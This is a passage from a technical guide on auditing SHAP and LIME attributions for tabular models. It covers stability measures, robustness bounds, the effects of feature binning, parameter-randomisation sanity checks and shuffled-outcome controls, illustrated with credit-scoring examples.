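Here $\phi(x)$ is the attribution for row $x$, and $\epsilon$ sets how far a neighbour $x'$ can be from $x$. A lower value means greater stability, but there is no pass threshold, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola only compare methods with each other. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, they use real rows from the test data as neighbours.

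In their two-feature example, LIME and SHAP attributions were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a neural network. They also explained random forests trained on standard tabular datasets, and in the Boston housing data they found two almost identical rows with very different attributions. Their search tried only 40 explanations per row for LIME and SHAP, so the maximum instability could be higher than they measured.

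Dividing by a small distance magnifies any noise in the explanations. In the earlier example with 100 background rows, two runs on the same applicant typically differed by 0.035. That noise alone gives a ratio of 0.35 for a neighbour at a distance of 0.1, and a ratio of 35 for one at a distance of 0.001.

Yeh and colleagues avoid the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution within a radius $r$:

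$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|$$

The largest change in attribution among nearby inputs has the same units as the attribution, so the auditor can compare it directly with the noise floor. It also stays finite when the model's output jumps. It is usually estimated by trying random neighbours. Trying more of them can raise the estimate but never lower it, so the report should state how many were tried.

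Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, objected that measures like these assume the model behaves alike on similar rows. If it doesn't, a faithful explanation should change. They therefore proposed three relative measures. Relative input stability is

$$\mathrm{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

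The divisions inside the norms are feature by feature, $p$ selects the type of norm, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Only neighbours with the same predicted class count. Relative output stability replaces the bottom of the fraction with the change in the model's raw score, such as the log-odds:

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\|h(x)-h(x')\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

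where $h$ is that score. Relative representation stability uses the relative change in a neural network's hidden layer instead. Despite their names, higher values of all three mean less stability.

Agarwal and colleagues tested seven methods, including a random control, on logistic regressions and neural networks trained on German credit, criminal justice and census income data. They used 100 test rows per dataset and 50 altered copies of each row. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output measures, by 12.7% on average.

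A practical weakness of the relative measures in tabular audits is that they divide by each feature's attribution, and SHAP values are often zero or close to it. RIS also divides by each feature's value, which is zero for many yes-or-no columns. Max-sensitivity with a separate record of the change in prediction is easier to interpret.

### A procedure for tables

1. Divide each numeric column by its standard deviation. Without a common scale, the distance between two rows depends on whether the table gives income in dollars or thousands of dollars.
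2. Choose changes that shouldn't matter to the decision, such as rounding or ordinary measurement error. Keep counts whole, use only valid categories, and recalculate any column that depends on an edited one, such as a debt-to-income ratio.
3. Discard rows that could not exist. If too few remain, use real applicants close to the original row.
4. Explain the original row and about 50 neighbours with the same background rows, output scale and explanation seed.
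5. For each neighbour, record the change in the prediction, whether the decision changed, the Euclidean distance between the attributions and the top-3 overlap.
6. Report the median and largest distances next to the noise floor, with separate figures for neighbours whose decision changed.

A switch from renting to owning is valid but not small, so it needs its own line in the results.

Because the background and seed stay fixed here but vary in the noise-floor runs, an edit can have a real effect that is smaller than the noise floor and can't be seen by comparing two ordinary runs. The auditor should compare the largest of 50 changes with the largest difference in 50 reruns, because it will usually exceed the typical difference between two runs even if the edits have no effect beyond noise.

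The change in prediction matters because SHAP values must sum to the prediction minus a baseline set by the background data. If the background is fixed and the prediction changes by $\Delta f$, the attribution must move by a Euclidean distance of at least $|\Delta f|/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of features. In a model with 16 features, a change of 0.08 in the prediction moves the attribution by at least 0.02. Two applicants can get the same decision with predictions of 0.55 and 0.90, so recording only the decision would miss this change.

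### Exact attributions that change abruptly

Suppose a model outputs 1 if either $x_1$ or $x_2$ exceeds 50, and 0 otherwise. The reference row is (0, 0). The four coalitions for two neighbouring rows are:

| Known features | Output for (51, 51) | Output for (49, 51) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

At (51, 51), whichever feature is added first raises the output to 1 and the other adds nothing, so the SHAP values are 0.5 and 0.5. At (49, 51), $x_1$ never changes the output, so the values are 0 and 1. The prediction is 1 for both rows and both attributions are exact, but the Euclidean distance between them is 0.71.

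Every measure gives a poor result here. Max-sensitivity is 0.71 at (51, 51) for any radius of 1 or more. The Lipschitz estimate has no upper limit. For example, the rows (50.01, 51) and (50, 51) are 0.01 apart but their attributions differ by 0.71, a ratio of 71. Relative input stability is 36 going from (51, 51) to (49, 51), but the reverse direction involves dividing by zero. Relative output stability depends entirely on the choice of $\epsilon_{\min}$, because the model's score doesn't change.

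The instability comes from the model, because either feature is enough for an output of 1 at (51, 51), but only $x_2$ is at (49, 51). In a real audit, one can confirm this by recomputing both attributions with exact TreeSHAP or with more coalitions, keeping the same background. If the gap remains, the next step can be to find the coalitions whose outputs changed, here by comparing the model's outputs at (51, 0) and (49, 0).

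Whether the change is a problem depends on what the explanation is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that someone debugging a model needs an exact account of its behaviour, including its erratic parts. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data may reasonably want explanations that are steadier than the model itself. A bank that sends refusal letters could end up giving different reasons to two applicants who differ by a rounding error. Both sets of SHAP values would be correct, but the bank might decide that a model with such sharp cut-offs is hard to justify.

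### Stable attributions that are useless

A method that gives every applicant the same attributions is perfectly stable but can still be wrong. Suppose the software in the earlier loan example always attributes 0.35 to late payment and 0.25 to high debt. All the sensitivity measures would be zero. But an applicant with neither problem has the reference prediction of 0.10, so both attributions should be zero, and the explanation is wrong by 0.60 in total.

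Checking that the values add up would expose this method, but smoothing can have a milder, less noticeable version of the same effect. SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME both use random copies of the row. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that both methods have a Lipschitz constant of $G/(2\sigma)$, where $G$ is the steepest slope of the model and $\sigma$ is the spread of the copies, so doubling the spread halves the constant.

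Making an explanation more stable can hide real differences between inputs. Suppose a model has one feature, and its output jumps from 0 to 1 when that feature reaches 50. A LIME-style method fits a line to equally weighted copies of an applicant's row, with normally distributed noise added to the feature. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the fitted slope is 0.40 for an applicant at 50 and 0.05 for one at 52. With a standard deviation of 10, the slopes are 0.040 and 0.039. The explanation is then very stable, but it no longer shows that one applicant is at the cut-off and the other is above it.

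Some smoothing can still help. On images of handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input reduced max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. An auditor who sees stability improve should rerun the faithfulness checks before deciding whether the new explanation is better.

### How far SHAP values can move

For a smooth model, there is a limit on how much a small edit can change the SHAP values. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved that

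$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\ \le\ 2\sqrt d\;K\;\|x-x'\|_2$$

For interventional SHAP, $K$ is the model's Lipschitz constant $L$. Changing the row from $x$ to $x'$ changes each coalition's output by at most $L\|x-x'\|$. A SHAP value is a weighted average of differences between two coalition outputs, so it changes by at most $2L\|x-x'\|$. The Euclidean distance between the two vectors of $d$ SHAP values is therefore at most $2\sqrt d\,L\|x-x'\|$.

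For conditional SHAP, $K = L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the largest absolute prediction and $M$ limits how quickly the distribution of the unknown features can shift as the known ones change. If the features are independent, $M$ is zero. For two standardised, normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, Lin and colleagues' formula gives $M = 1.54$. If a model's predictions lie between 0 and 1 and $L = 0.5$, $K$ is 3.58, so the limit for conditional SHAP is about seven times the limit for interventional SHAP.

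These limits are worst cases, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they are often much too high. The earlier logistic regression, with coefficients of 2.0 and 0.5 and explained on the log-odds scale, has a Lipschitz constant of 2.06, so the theorem limits the change in its interventional SHAP values to 5.8 times the distance between the rows. But the larger coefficient is 2.0, so the exact values never change by more than 2.0 times that distance.

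The theorem is more useful as a guide to what makes attributions unstable. Lin and colleagues trained neural networks on wine-quality data with increasing amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower $L$. Networks with more weight decay had more stable Shapley attributions for all three ways of filling in unknown features.

### Why the bound fails for trees

A decision tree has no finite Lipschitz constant. An arbitrarily small change in a feature can cross a split and shift the output by a fixed amount, so no constant multiple of the input change bounds the output change. The theorem assumes a finite $L$, so it doesn't apply to single trees, random forests or boosted trees. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) likewise lists a smooth model among its conditions for SHAP values to vary continuously, along with a sufficiently regular background distribution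 and a stable sampling procedure.

One step in Lin and colleagues' proof still works for trees. If $v$ and $v'$ list the outputs of all the coalitions for the two rows, then

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\ \le\ \sqrt{2/d}\;\|v-v'\|_2$$

In the example with the cut-off at 50, only one coalition's output changed, by 1, so the attribution could change by at most 1. It actually changed by 0.71. When there are few enough features to enumerate the coalitions, an auditor can use this inequality to check that a large change in the attribution has a matching change in the model's outputs.

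Averaging many trees makes the jumps smaller. Suppose a forest has 100 trees that each apply the same either-or rule, but with cut-offs spread evenly between 45 and 55. Moving from (51, 51) to (49, 51) crosses the cut-offs of only 20 trees. The prediction stays at 0.60 and the SHAP values go from (0.30, 0.30) to (0.20, 0.40), a distance of 0.14, compared with 0.71 for the single tree. Each crossing is still a jump, so the Lipschitz estimate can be arbitrarily high, but max-sensitivity is much lower. Auditors of tree ensembles should therefore rely on max-sensitivity.

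*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that small changes in the training data can alter the trees significantly, which changes the attributions even if the applicant's row stays the same.

### Nearby rows with a different decision

In *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026) compare each row with nearby counterfactuals, which are plausible altered rows that get a different decision. Random edits to a row may be implausible or miss the changes that affect the model's output. They generate the counterfactuals with the program DiCE using several random seeds, remove duplicates and keep the $K$ nearest, then measure how far each feature's SHAP value shifts. All the explanations use interventional SHAP, the same background data and the log-odds scale.

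They applied this to four tabular datasets commonly used in fairness research. The models were logistic regressions, neural networks, single decision trees, and boosted and bagged trees. Within each model, they compared how stable the explanations were for different groups of people and identified the features that shifted most.

These shifts partly reflect a real change in the model's output. A counterfactual has a different decision, so its log-odds differ from the original's and the SHAP values have to change. For a logistic regression, the size of the shift is known in advance. If a counterfactual raises the debt ratio by 0.3 and the coefficient is 2.0, the SHAP value for debt rises by 0.6 and no other value changes. In a tree model, the same edit can also change the SHAP values of unedited features through interactions. Measuring those changes separately gives the auditor a better indication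 of how erratic the explanations are than the total shift does.

If a model gives one group more confident predictions, that group's members are further from the decision boundary, so their nearest counterfactuals are further away and their SHAP values shift more. Käsbohrer and colleagues report the distance to the boundary partly for this reason. They also report how many usable counterfactuals each row had. An auditor who finds less stable explanations for one group should first compare people from different groups at similar distances from the boundary.

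### Binning and category encoding

Analysts often replace exact ages with age bands before passing data to a model or an explainer, which changes the input for every applicant. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, sorted ages into 12 bands of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its band. For one person in the ACS Income data, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth, although the model was the same and still predicted a low income. Across their experiments, age moved by as many as 20 places in some rankings. When age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places.

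Category encoding had a similar effect. Combining White and Asian people, or White and Black people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to almost zero. A model can't use a distinction that the encoding removed, so a value near zero may be correct for the encoded column. But as with the sex column in the earlier census example, that value doesn't show that the model treats the original groups alike.

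The researchers also showed how a company could exploit this by using an optimisation program to choose age bands that lowered the rank of age without retraining the model or changing most predictions. These bands generally hid the importance of age better than equal-width bands did. An auditor should therefore compute attributions on the inputs that the deployed model receives, and ask who chose any bands and when.

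Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested whether such effects exceed the noise floor. The model was a random forest of 200 trees trained on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel kept the model fixed and replaced each age with the midpoint of its band, using three, five or ten bands. The bands either had equal widths or held roughly equal numbers of people. For each set of bands, Patel used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the model's predictions for the same 120 people.

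For KernelSHAP, Patel proved that this is the same as explaining the original model for a person with a banded age against background data with banded ages. It makes no difference whether the banding happens before or after KernelSHAP mixes the person's values with background values. With three bands, the average change in age was 6.4 years, so this was not always a small edit. The table divides the median change in the age attribution by the noise floor of the same method:

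| Age bands | SHAP change ÷ noise floor | LIME change ÷ noise floor | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.23 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

SHAP's change exceeded its noise floor in all six cases, and LIME's did so in two. This doesn't mean that LIME is more reliable, because its noise floor is much higher. Patel put the methods on a common scale by dividing each attribution by the total of the absolute attributions. On that scale, rerunning the explanation typically moved age's share by 0.0044 for LIME and 0.0009 for KernelSHAP, and LIME's change exceeded its own noise floor in only one case. If the two methods swapped noise floors, each method's change would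 exceed the floor in four cases.

Noise does not fully explain the difference, since with ten bands LIME's change was smaller than even SHAP's noise floor. Patel offers two other possible reasons. SHAP values have to add up, so a change in the prediction must show up in some feature's value, whereas LIME can absorb it in the intercept of its fitted line. LIME also fits a straight line through an output that now changes in steps, which may average them out. The experiment could not separate these explanations. Patel also used the same seed before and after banding but different seeds for the noise floor, so a ratio of 0.06 means the effect is small compared with LIME's run-to-run variation, not that it is absent.

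In Patel's experiment, the feature rankings hardly moved. The median top-3 overlap was 1.00 in every case, and the median rank correlation never fell below 0.979. A letter listing the top three reasons would usually have stayed the same, but a report stating how much age contributed would have changed. With three equal-width bands, the SHAP value for age changed by more than the 95th percentile of the noise for 94% of people, while their predicted class stayed the same. Hwang, Bell and colleagues found large drops in rank, but they used XGBoost models and different data, and Patel tested only one feature of one forest.

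## Testing attributions against a model with random parameters

An attribution can be perfectly stable because it ignores the model, like the software in the last section that gave every applicant the same two numbers. A parameter randomisation test checks for this. The auditor replaces what the model learned with random values, explains the same rows again and compares the two sets of attributions. If they are alike, they don't reflect anything the model learned.

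### The original test on image models

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map is an attribution with one number per pixel, usually drawn as a heat map. People tended to judge these maps by eye, but a map that outlines the object in a picture looks convincing whether or not the model used that outline.

They randomised neural networks in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts at the output and reinitialises one more layer at each step, until nothing the network learned is left. Independent randomisation reinitialises a single layer and keeps the others as trained, which isolates the map's dependence on that layer. Their largest network, a classifier of photographs called Inception v3, took 17 steps to randomise completely. (They also proposed a second test, which retrains the model on permuted outcomes.)

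Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's later layers, passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when all the network's parameters were random. Guided Backpropagation calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the layers. Its maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model.

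The results for Integrated Gradients, and for the simpler method of multiplying each gradient by its input, depended on whether the attributions kept their signs. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. The correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, had argued for signed values in *A Note about*, their reply to an earlier version of the work. Yeh and colleagues found the same difference after randomising the last layer of another image network. For gradients, Integrated Gradients and smoothed versions of both, the correlations were 0.10 to 0.18 with signs and 0.57 to 0.62 without.

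### A linear example

The split arises because these methods multiply a quantity from the model by a quantity from the input. Interventional SHAP does the same on a linear model, where each SHAP value is a weight times the feature's deviation from its mean. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) notes that SHAP and Integrated Gradients coincide exactly in this case.

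Suppose a linear model has four features:

| Feature | Deviation from mean | Trained weight | SHAP value, trained | Random weight | SHAP value, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.35 |

The order of the features by absolute attribution is 1, 2, 3, 4 for the trained model and 1, 2, 4, 3 for the random model, which gives a rank correlation of 0.8. The order by signed attribution, from highest to lowest, is 1, 3, 4, 2 for the trained model and 2, 3, 4, 1 for the random model, which gives a rank correlation of −0.8.

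The 0.8 agreement comes from the applicant's row. The absolute weights alone have a rank correlation of −0.6, but multiplying both sets of weights by the same deviations, the largest of which is eight times the smallest, raises it to 0.8. An auditor who saw only the 0.8 might wrongly conclude that SHAP barely depends on the model.

The correlation of −0.8 doesn't mean much either, because it comes from a single random draw. Reversing the sign of every random weight would turn it into 0.8. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, the signed correlation averages zero over many draws. The absolute correlation averages more than zero, about 0.65 for this row if the weights are normally distributed.

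Individual draws vary widely around these averages. The signed correlation has a standard deviation of 0.66 here, so a single draw gives almost no information about the average. Averaging 100 draws reduces the standard error to about 0.07. The auditor should use many random models and report the average signed correlation with its spread.

### Randomising a tabular model

For a neural network, the auditor reinitialises all the weights, and any stored values in normalisation layers, with the procedure that started the original training. The architecture, input scaling and background data stay the same. The auditor can also shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes as a variant of the 2018 test. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights and changes only their arrangement.

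Tree ensembles have no weights to reinitialise, so the test needs adapting. The simplest adaptation is to permute the output values among the leaves of each tree. In the earlier fever and cough tree, one leaf outputs 80 and the other three output 0, with a quarter of the training rows in each. The 80 can end up in any of the four leaves. For a patient with both symptoms, the SHAP values are:

| Leaf that outputs 80 | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of cough |
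|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms (as trained) | 30 | 30 |
| Fever only | 10 | −30 |
| Cough only | −30 | 10 |
| Neither | −10 | −10 |

Each column averages zero. This is true of any tree, because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs, so averaging them over all permutations is the same as explaining a tree whose leaves all hold the same value, which gives SHAP values of zero. One permutation isn't enough in this example because a quarter of them leave the tree unchanged, but this is not a concern in an ensemble of hundreds of trees.

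Permuting the leaf values doesn't change the splits, so the model still splits on the same features at the same cut-offs. A third symptom that the tree never uses would get an attribution of zero in all four rows of the table. Features near the top of many trees may also keep fairly large attributions, because they still separate large groups of data points.

To remove that information too, the auditor can randomise the splits by giving each one a randomly chosen feature and a cut-off drawn from that feature's column. This keeps the number of trees, their shapes and the leaf values. The training-count version of TreeSHAP also needs new counts, because the old ones belong to the old splits.

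### Why exact SHAP responds

SHAP values depend on a model's weights or splits only through its outputs. If randomisation changes the total that the SHAP values must add up to, at least one of them has to change. Unlike Guided Backpropagation, exact SHAP therefore can't produce attributions that are independent of the model.

Conversely, reordering the trees in a forest or the hidden units in a network rearranges the parameters without changing any prediction, so the SHAP values should stay the same. Sarpong and Commey call this property implementation invariance and say that exact SHAP, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP have it. They say that DeepSHAP, a faster approximation that passes contributions back through a network's layers, has it only conditionally, so the randomisation test is more informative for DeepSHAP.

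When attributions labelled as SHAP fail the test, the fault is therefore somewhere in the way the bank computed them:

- **Software errors.** An explainer built before the randomisation may still hold a copy of the trained trees.
- **The wrong output.** The function under explanation may return saved scores instead of running the model. Or it may return the final decision, which a separate rule, such as automatic refusal after a recent bankruptcy, can fix whatever the model predicts.
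- **Poor approximations.** Some systems train a neural network to imitate SHAP values quickly, as Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did for their user study. If that network reads only the applicant's row, it will go on reproducing attributions for the old model.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Software that swaps the labels of income and debt would pass, because the mislabelled values still change when the model's parameters are randomised. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls sensitivity to parameters a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation.

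Comparing attributions with known contributions is a stricter check. *DynSHAP* (2026), which extends SHAP to survival models that use data collected over time, tested three estimators against exact values on a linear model. Two were correct to within rounding error. The third had a typical error of 0.05, possibly because the regressions it uses to model dependence between features fitted patterns in data that had none. A randomisation test would probably miss an error like that, since the estimates still depend on the model.

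### A procedure for tables

1. Choose around 100 rows, including the decisions under audit, and explain them twice with the trained model, using new random seeds and background rows each time. Record the rank correlation between the two runs.
2. Randomise the whole model and build a new explainer. Confirm that the predictions have changed.
3. Explain the same rows with the settings and background data from the first run.
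4. For each row, calculate the signed rank correlation with the trained model's attributions. Leave out features that neither model uses.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with about 100 random models, or with fewer rows if KernelSHAP makes this too slow.
6. Compare the average with the correlation from step 1.

A correct implementation should give an average near zero in step 6. The attributions fail if they agree with those of random models about as well as two runs on the trained model agree with each other. If the result falls in between, individual features need a closer look, particularly after a leaf permutation, because it preserves much of the trees.

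Ranks are safer here than distances or faithfulness scores, because a random model's outputs often cover a much narrower range. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, randomised successive layers of a language model that classified film reviews. For one review, the infidelity of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.75 to between 0.003 and 0.14. Lower infidelity normally indicates better attributions, but here it fell only because the attributions had smaller changes in output to predict.

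### Noise can pass the test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) noticed that the test contradicted other evidence. Guided Backpropagation did poorly on it, but did better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients when the researchers blurred the most important regions of 1,000 images and measured how much the model's output fell.

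Part of their explanation is that the test rewards noise. They proved that a common measure of image similarity is lowest, on average, when the two maps are statistically unrelated. Random numbers therefore get an excellent score, and methods with noisy maps, such as plain gradients, get a better score than they deserve. Rank correlation has the same weakness, which is why the procedure above starts with two runs on the trained model:

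| Attribution | Signed correlation, two runs on the trained model | Signed correlation, trained and random models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact SHAP with fixed background data | 1 | 0 on average |
| Random numbers | 0 on average | 0 on average |
| The applicant's deviations from the mean | 1 | 1 |

An attribution passes only if it is consistent with itself and differs from the random models' attributions. The last row is the tabular equivalent of an edge detector because it depends on the applicant and not on the model.

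### Partly random models

Binder and colleagues also object to randomising a network from the output downwards, because the early layers still work as trained and strong signals from them tend to dominate the output whatever random weights come next. Similarly, in the linear example with normally distributed random weights, a feature that deviates twice as far as another makes the larger absolute contribution in 70% of draws, and one that deviates four times as far does so in 84%. Binder and colleagues proved a similar result for signals inside a network and argue that it also applies to Shapley values.

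Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 image classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful explanation should therefore hardly change, and only a less faithful one could do better on the randomisation test.

They accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations. But they conclude that the result should count only as a yes or no, and that a lower similarity score doesn't make one passing method better than another. Some later work follows this advice. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, cites these shortcomings and uses the test only alongside other evidence, with signed rank correlation as one of its measures. In a tabular audit, randomising the whole model at once avoids most of the problem.

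### Confounding by the input

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of the 2018 failures may be due to the tasks rather than the methods. If the object fills most of the picture, maps for trained and random networks will both tend to follow it. Their version of the test combines several objects or object parts in one image, so that the relevant area is separate from the rest. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), even Guided Backpropagation passes that version.

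A table row with one extreme value creates the same difficulty. If an applicant has twenty times the average debt, debt will probably rank near the top by absolute attribution under almost any model that uses it. If all four deviations in the linear example had been equal, the absolute correlation would have averaged zero over random draws instead of 0.65. The test sample should therefore include plenty of rows without extreme values, and the auditor should check whether high correlations come mainly from the unusual applicants.

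### Two repairs and their limits

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two new versions of the test. The first averages each explanation over about 50 slightly altered copies of the input to reduce noise before comparing models. Gradient-based methods scored noticeably worse this way, which supports the view that noise had been raising their scores. Adding random noise to tabular data can produce invalid categories, so an auditor using SHAP would do better to average several runs on the original row with different background rows.

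The second version drops the comparison between explanations. It measures how spread out the attribution values are, before and after complete randomisation:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the explanation of the trained model and $\hat e$ is the explanation of the model with random parameters. To calculate $\xi$, the auditor sorts the attribution values into bins and computes the entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of values in bin $i$. Random parameters should give a less orderly explanation, so $q$ should be positive.

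Computing $q$ from binned SHAP values works poorly with few features. In the linear example, dividing each set of four SHAP values into four bins of equal width gives $q = 0.33$, but using three bins gives $q = 0$. An image has thousands of pixels to fill the bins, while a credit model may have only ten or twenty features, so signed rank correlation over many draws is a better choice for most tables.

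The improvement was modest even on images. Hedström and colleagues scored the reliability of each version of the test from 0 to 1 by checking whether its results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. The entropy version beat the original in 12 of 16 combinations of dataset, network and explanation methods, but its scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, compared with 0.52 to 0.69 for the original. All ten explanation methods they examined, including Guided Backpropagation, changed to some degree under randomisation, so all ten passed when the test was treated as yes-or-no.

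The catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, a German AI research centre, includes a test that complements parameter randomisation. Kindermans and colleagues shift the inputs by a constant and adjust the model so that its outputs stay the same. The explanation should not change either. For a table, the auditor can add 1,000 to every income, including those in the background data, and subtract 1,000 inside the model. Exact SHAP values will be identical before and after, so any difference beyond rounding points to a software error.

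### Published results for SHAP

Very little published evidence covers SHAP. Sarpong and Commey's survey of July 2026 includes a table of results from randomisation tests, and its entry for KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP is blank, meaning that they make no claim either way. Almost all of the 105 works they analysed date from before the end of 2024, but no later result for a tabular model appears to have been published. (Their table also lists Integrated Gradients as a plain pass, although the 2018 result depended on keeping the signs.)

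A few results exist for neural networks outside tabular data. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020), a paper mainly about image classifiers, the rank correlation between attributions before and after reinitialising the last layer was 0.11 for SHAP, 0.30 for both gradients and Integrated Gradients, and 0.49 for removing one feature at a time. Hedström and colleagues included GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation, in their image experiments. Neither study shows how KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP behaves on a credit model.

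For exact SHAP, the mathematics closes much of this gap, but it doesn't show that a particular bank's software is correct. Before testing the credit model, an auditor can get a reference result by running the same procedure on a logistic regression with the same columns. If the random coefficients are drawn symmetrically around zero, the average signed correlation should be zero, so a clearly different average would reveal a fault in the test or the software.

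## Testing attributions against shuffled outcomes and columns

A model trained on noise still has learned parameters, so its attributions can pass the parameter randomisation test. To check whether an attribution reflects a real pattern in the data, the auditor has to break that pattern, retrain the model and see whether the attribution shrinks.

Outcome shuffling randomly reassigns outcomes across rows, so each applicant gets some other applicant's repayment record. Column shuffling does the same to a single feature. A third control adds columns of random values to the original data, and their attributions show how much credit a useless feature can get.

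| Control | Links it breaks | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome shuffling | Between the outcome and every feature | Whether the model learned anything real, and how large attributions get when there is nothing to learn |
| Column shuffling | Between one column and all the others, including the outcome | Whether a meaningless column with the same values would get as much credit |
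| Random features | None | Which real features get no more credit than useless ones |

All three tests retrain the model, unlike permutation importance, which keeps the fitted model. They therefore test how the bank builds its models. They can't show that the attribution for a particular refusal is wrong about the model that produced that refusal.

### A column that the model memorises

Suppose a bank trains a model on eight past applicants, four of whom defaulted. The only feature is the employer, and each applicant has a different employer. The model has a separate weight for each employer, and after training it outputs 0.90 for the four defaulters and 0.10 for the others. The average output is 0.50, so the SHAP value is 0.40 for each defaulter and −0.40 for each of the others. The mean absolute SHAP value is therefore 0.40.

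If the auditor shuffles the employers and retrains, each employer still belongs to exactly one applicant, so the model can memorise the outcomes as easily as before. The mean absolute SHAP value is again 0.40. Shuffling the outcomes gives the same result. If a new applicant's employer was not in the training data, the model has no weight for it, so the output is 0.50 and the SHAP value is zero.

The SHAP values are correct in every case. If the auditor gives a defaulter the employer of someone who repaid, the output falls from 0.90 to 0.10. But the employer doesn't help predict future defaults, and an auditor can't tell that from the mean absolute SHAP value on the training rows.

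### Running the controls

For outcome shuffling:

1. Set aside held-out rows, or divide the table into folds that take turns being held out. Tune and train the model, then explain the held-out rows. Record the held-out accuracy and each feature's mean absolute SHAP value.
2. Permute the outcomes across all rows. Keep the features and the split as they were.
3. Tune, train and explain again, using the shuffled outcomes throughout.
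4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 19 times, and preferably 99 times or more.

For column shuffling:

1. Start with the same results for the real data.
2. Permute one column across all rows. Shuffle a categorical column before one-hot encoding, so that every row keeps a valid category.
3. Tune, train and explain again, and record the shuffled column's mean absolute SHAP value and the held-out accuracy.
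4. Repeat with at least 19 different permutations, then restore the column before testing another.

For random features:

1. Add several random columns to the table.
2. Tune and train a model on the enlarged table and explain the held-out rows.
3. Compare each real feature with the random ones.
4. Repeat with new random values and a new training seed, because a single draw may be unusual.

Retuning matters because the original settings suited the real data. A search on shuffled data might choose much stronger regularisation, which would shrink the attributions. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) reran the whole cross-validation and settings search for each of 200 outcome shuffles, with the features and folds fixed, and compared predictive $R^2$ each time. An auditor should make this comparison before looking at any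 attributions. If the real model predicts no better than models trained on shuffled outcomes, its attributions don't show what drives default.

Outcome shuffling can also test the attribution method, as Adebayo and colleagues did for images. For each row, the auditor compares the signed attributions from the real model with those from the models trained on shuffled outcomes. If the two sets of attributions agree closely in every shuffle, they don't depend on what the model learned.

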